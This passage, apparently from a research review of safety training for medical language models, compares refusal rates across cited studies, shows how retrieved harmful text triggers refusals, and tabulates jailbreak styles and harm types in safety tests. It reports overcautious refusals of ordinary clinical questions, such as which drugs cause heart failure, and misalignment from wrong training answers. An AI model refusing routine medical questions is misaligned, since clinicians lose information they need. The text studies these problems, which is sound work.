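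Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome brought both attack rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. The model lost information about side effects that a medical model needs. The best result came from keeping that information and adding a label after each training passage to mark it as safe or unsafe, which gave attack rates of 7.6 and 2.2 per cent and accuracy of 75 per cent.

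The models were tiny and the world was very simple, so these percentages are weak evidence about a real medical model. The mechanism is more widely relevant because real pharmacology also works in both directions.

### Needless refusals

MedSafetyWorld's definition of harm would cause problems in a clinic. It classifies "Which drugs can cause heart failure?" as a harmful question, but a doctor might ask it to find out why a patient has become breathless, and a model that refused to answer would be withholding routine information.

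Alarming words can lead a model to refuse a safe question. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test of medical models, includes safe questions about topics such as managing suicidal thoughts and using opioids in palliative care. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) instead tests dangerous requests presented as clinical, educational or emergency questions. A model trained on only one of these two kinds of question may learn to judge questions by their vocabulary.

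Outright refusals of ordinary medical questions seem rare in recent commercial models. *HealMed* (2026) gave four models 400 questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44 per cent overall, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o's rate was higher in Swahili (1.5 per cent) and Zulu (2 per cent), although the Zulu figure represents only eight answers. The count excluded partial refusals, and the questions probably sounded less alarming than CLINIC's.

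Refusal rates can be much higher in other settings. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that 72 models refused an average of 11.9 per cent of harmless instructions. Rates also vary with the test used. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that several models refused far more harmless requests on one standard test than on another.

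Studies disagree about whether safer models must refuse more. *BioTIER* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 models in which those that blocked more toxic prompts also rejected more harmless ones. The robot study found no such link across its 72 models, but among closely related models with good safety scores, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more. The trade-off isn't fixed, since *BioTIER* also describes training with structured reasoning that reduced needless refusals without making models less safe.

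Retrieving documents can cause refusals beyond those that come from training. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text in retrieved passages can make a model refuse a harmless question. A hospital system that retrieves a passage on poisoning could therefore refuse to answer a question about an antidote.

Attack success rate doesn't measure needless refusals, since a model that refused everything would score zero. Wang and colleagues report no test of needless refusals for their safety-trained models. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues say that Aloe's rate of needless refusals was "minimal" in a separate evaluation, but give no figure.

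### Which kinds of variety have been tested

Many safety tests now vary their questions in several ways. *CARES*, for example, has more than 18,000 medical prompts covering eight safety principles, four levels of harm and four styles of request, including role-play. Such a test can show where a model fails, but finding out how varied its training data should have been takes an experiment that changes that data.

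| Kind of variety | Evidence from training | Evidence from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Generator models | Wang and colleagues compared sources, outside medicine | Five models wrote the questions for *JMedEthicBench* |
| Types of harm | Han and colleagues used nine principles, with no comparison of fewer | *CARES* covers eight principles |
| Phrasing and attack style | Aloe's data has at least 20 jailbreak styles, with no comparison of fewer | *CARES* covers four styles |
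| Patient groups | No comparison | PatientSafetyBench includes bias and stigma |
| Languages | No comparison | *HealMed* covers nine languages |

None of these studies supports a numerical minimum for sources, types of harm, patient groups, languages or examples. The 50 per cent mixture in Shi and colleagues' experiment isn't a minimum, because safety kept improving beyond it. OpenAI found that misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but that concerns how much bad data a model can tolerate, not how varied the good data must be. No one has tested whether safety examples need to cover a patient's whole history, which TIMER-Instruct tried to cover for ordinary questions.

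Finding the minimum number of harm types needed in training would require training models on the same number of examples from, say, two, four or eight types. The test would need to include harm types left out of training and legitimate questions that resemble harmful ones. Aloe's results suggest repeating the experiment at several model sizes, since the minimum may depend on size.
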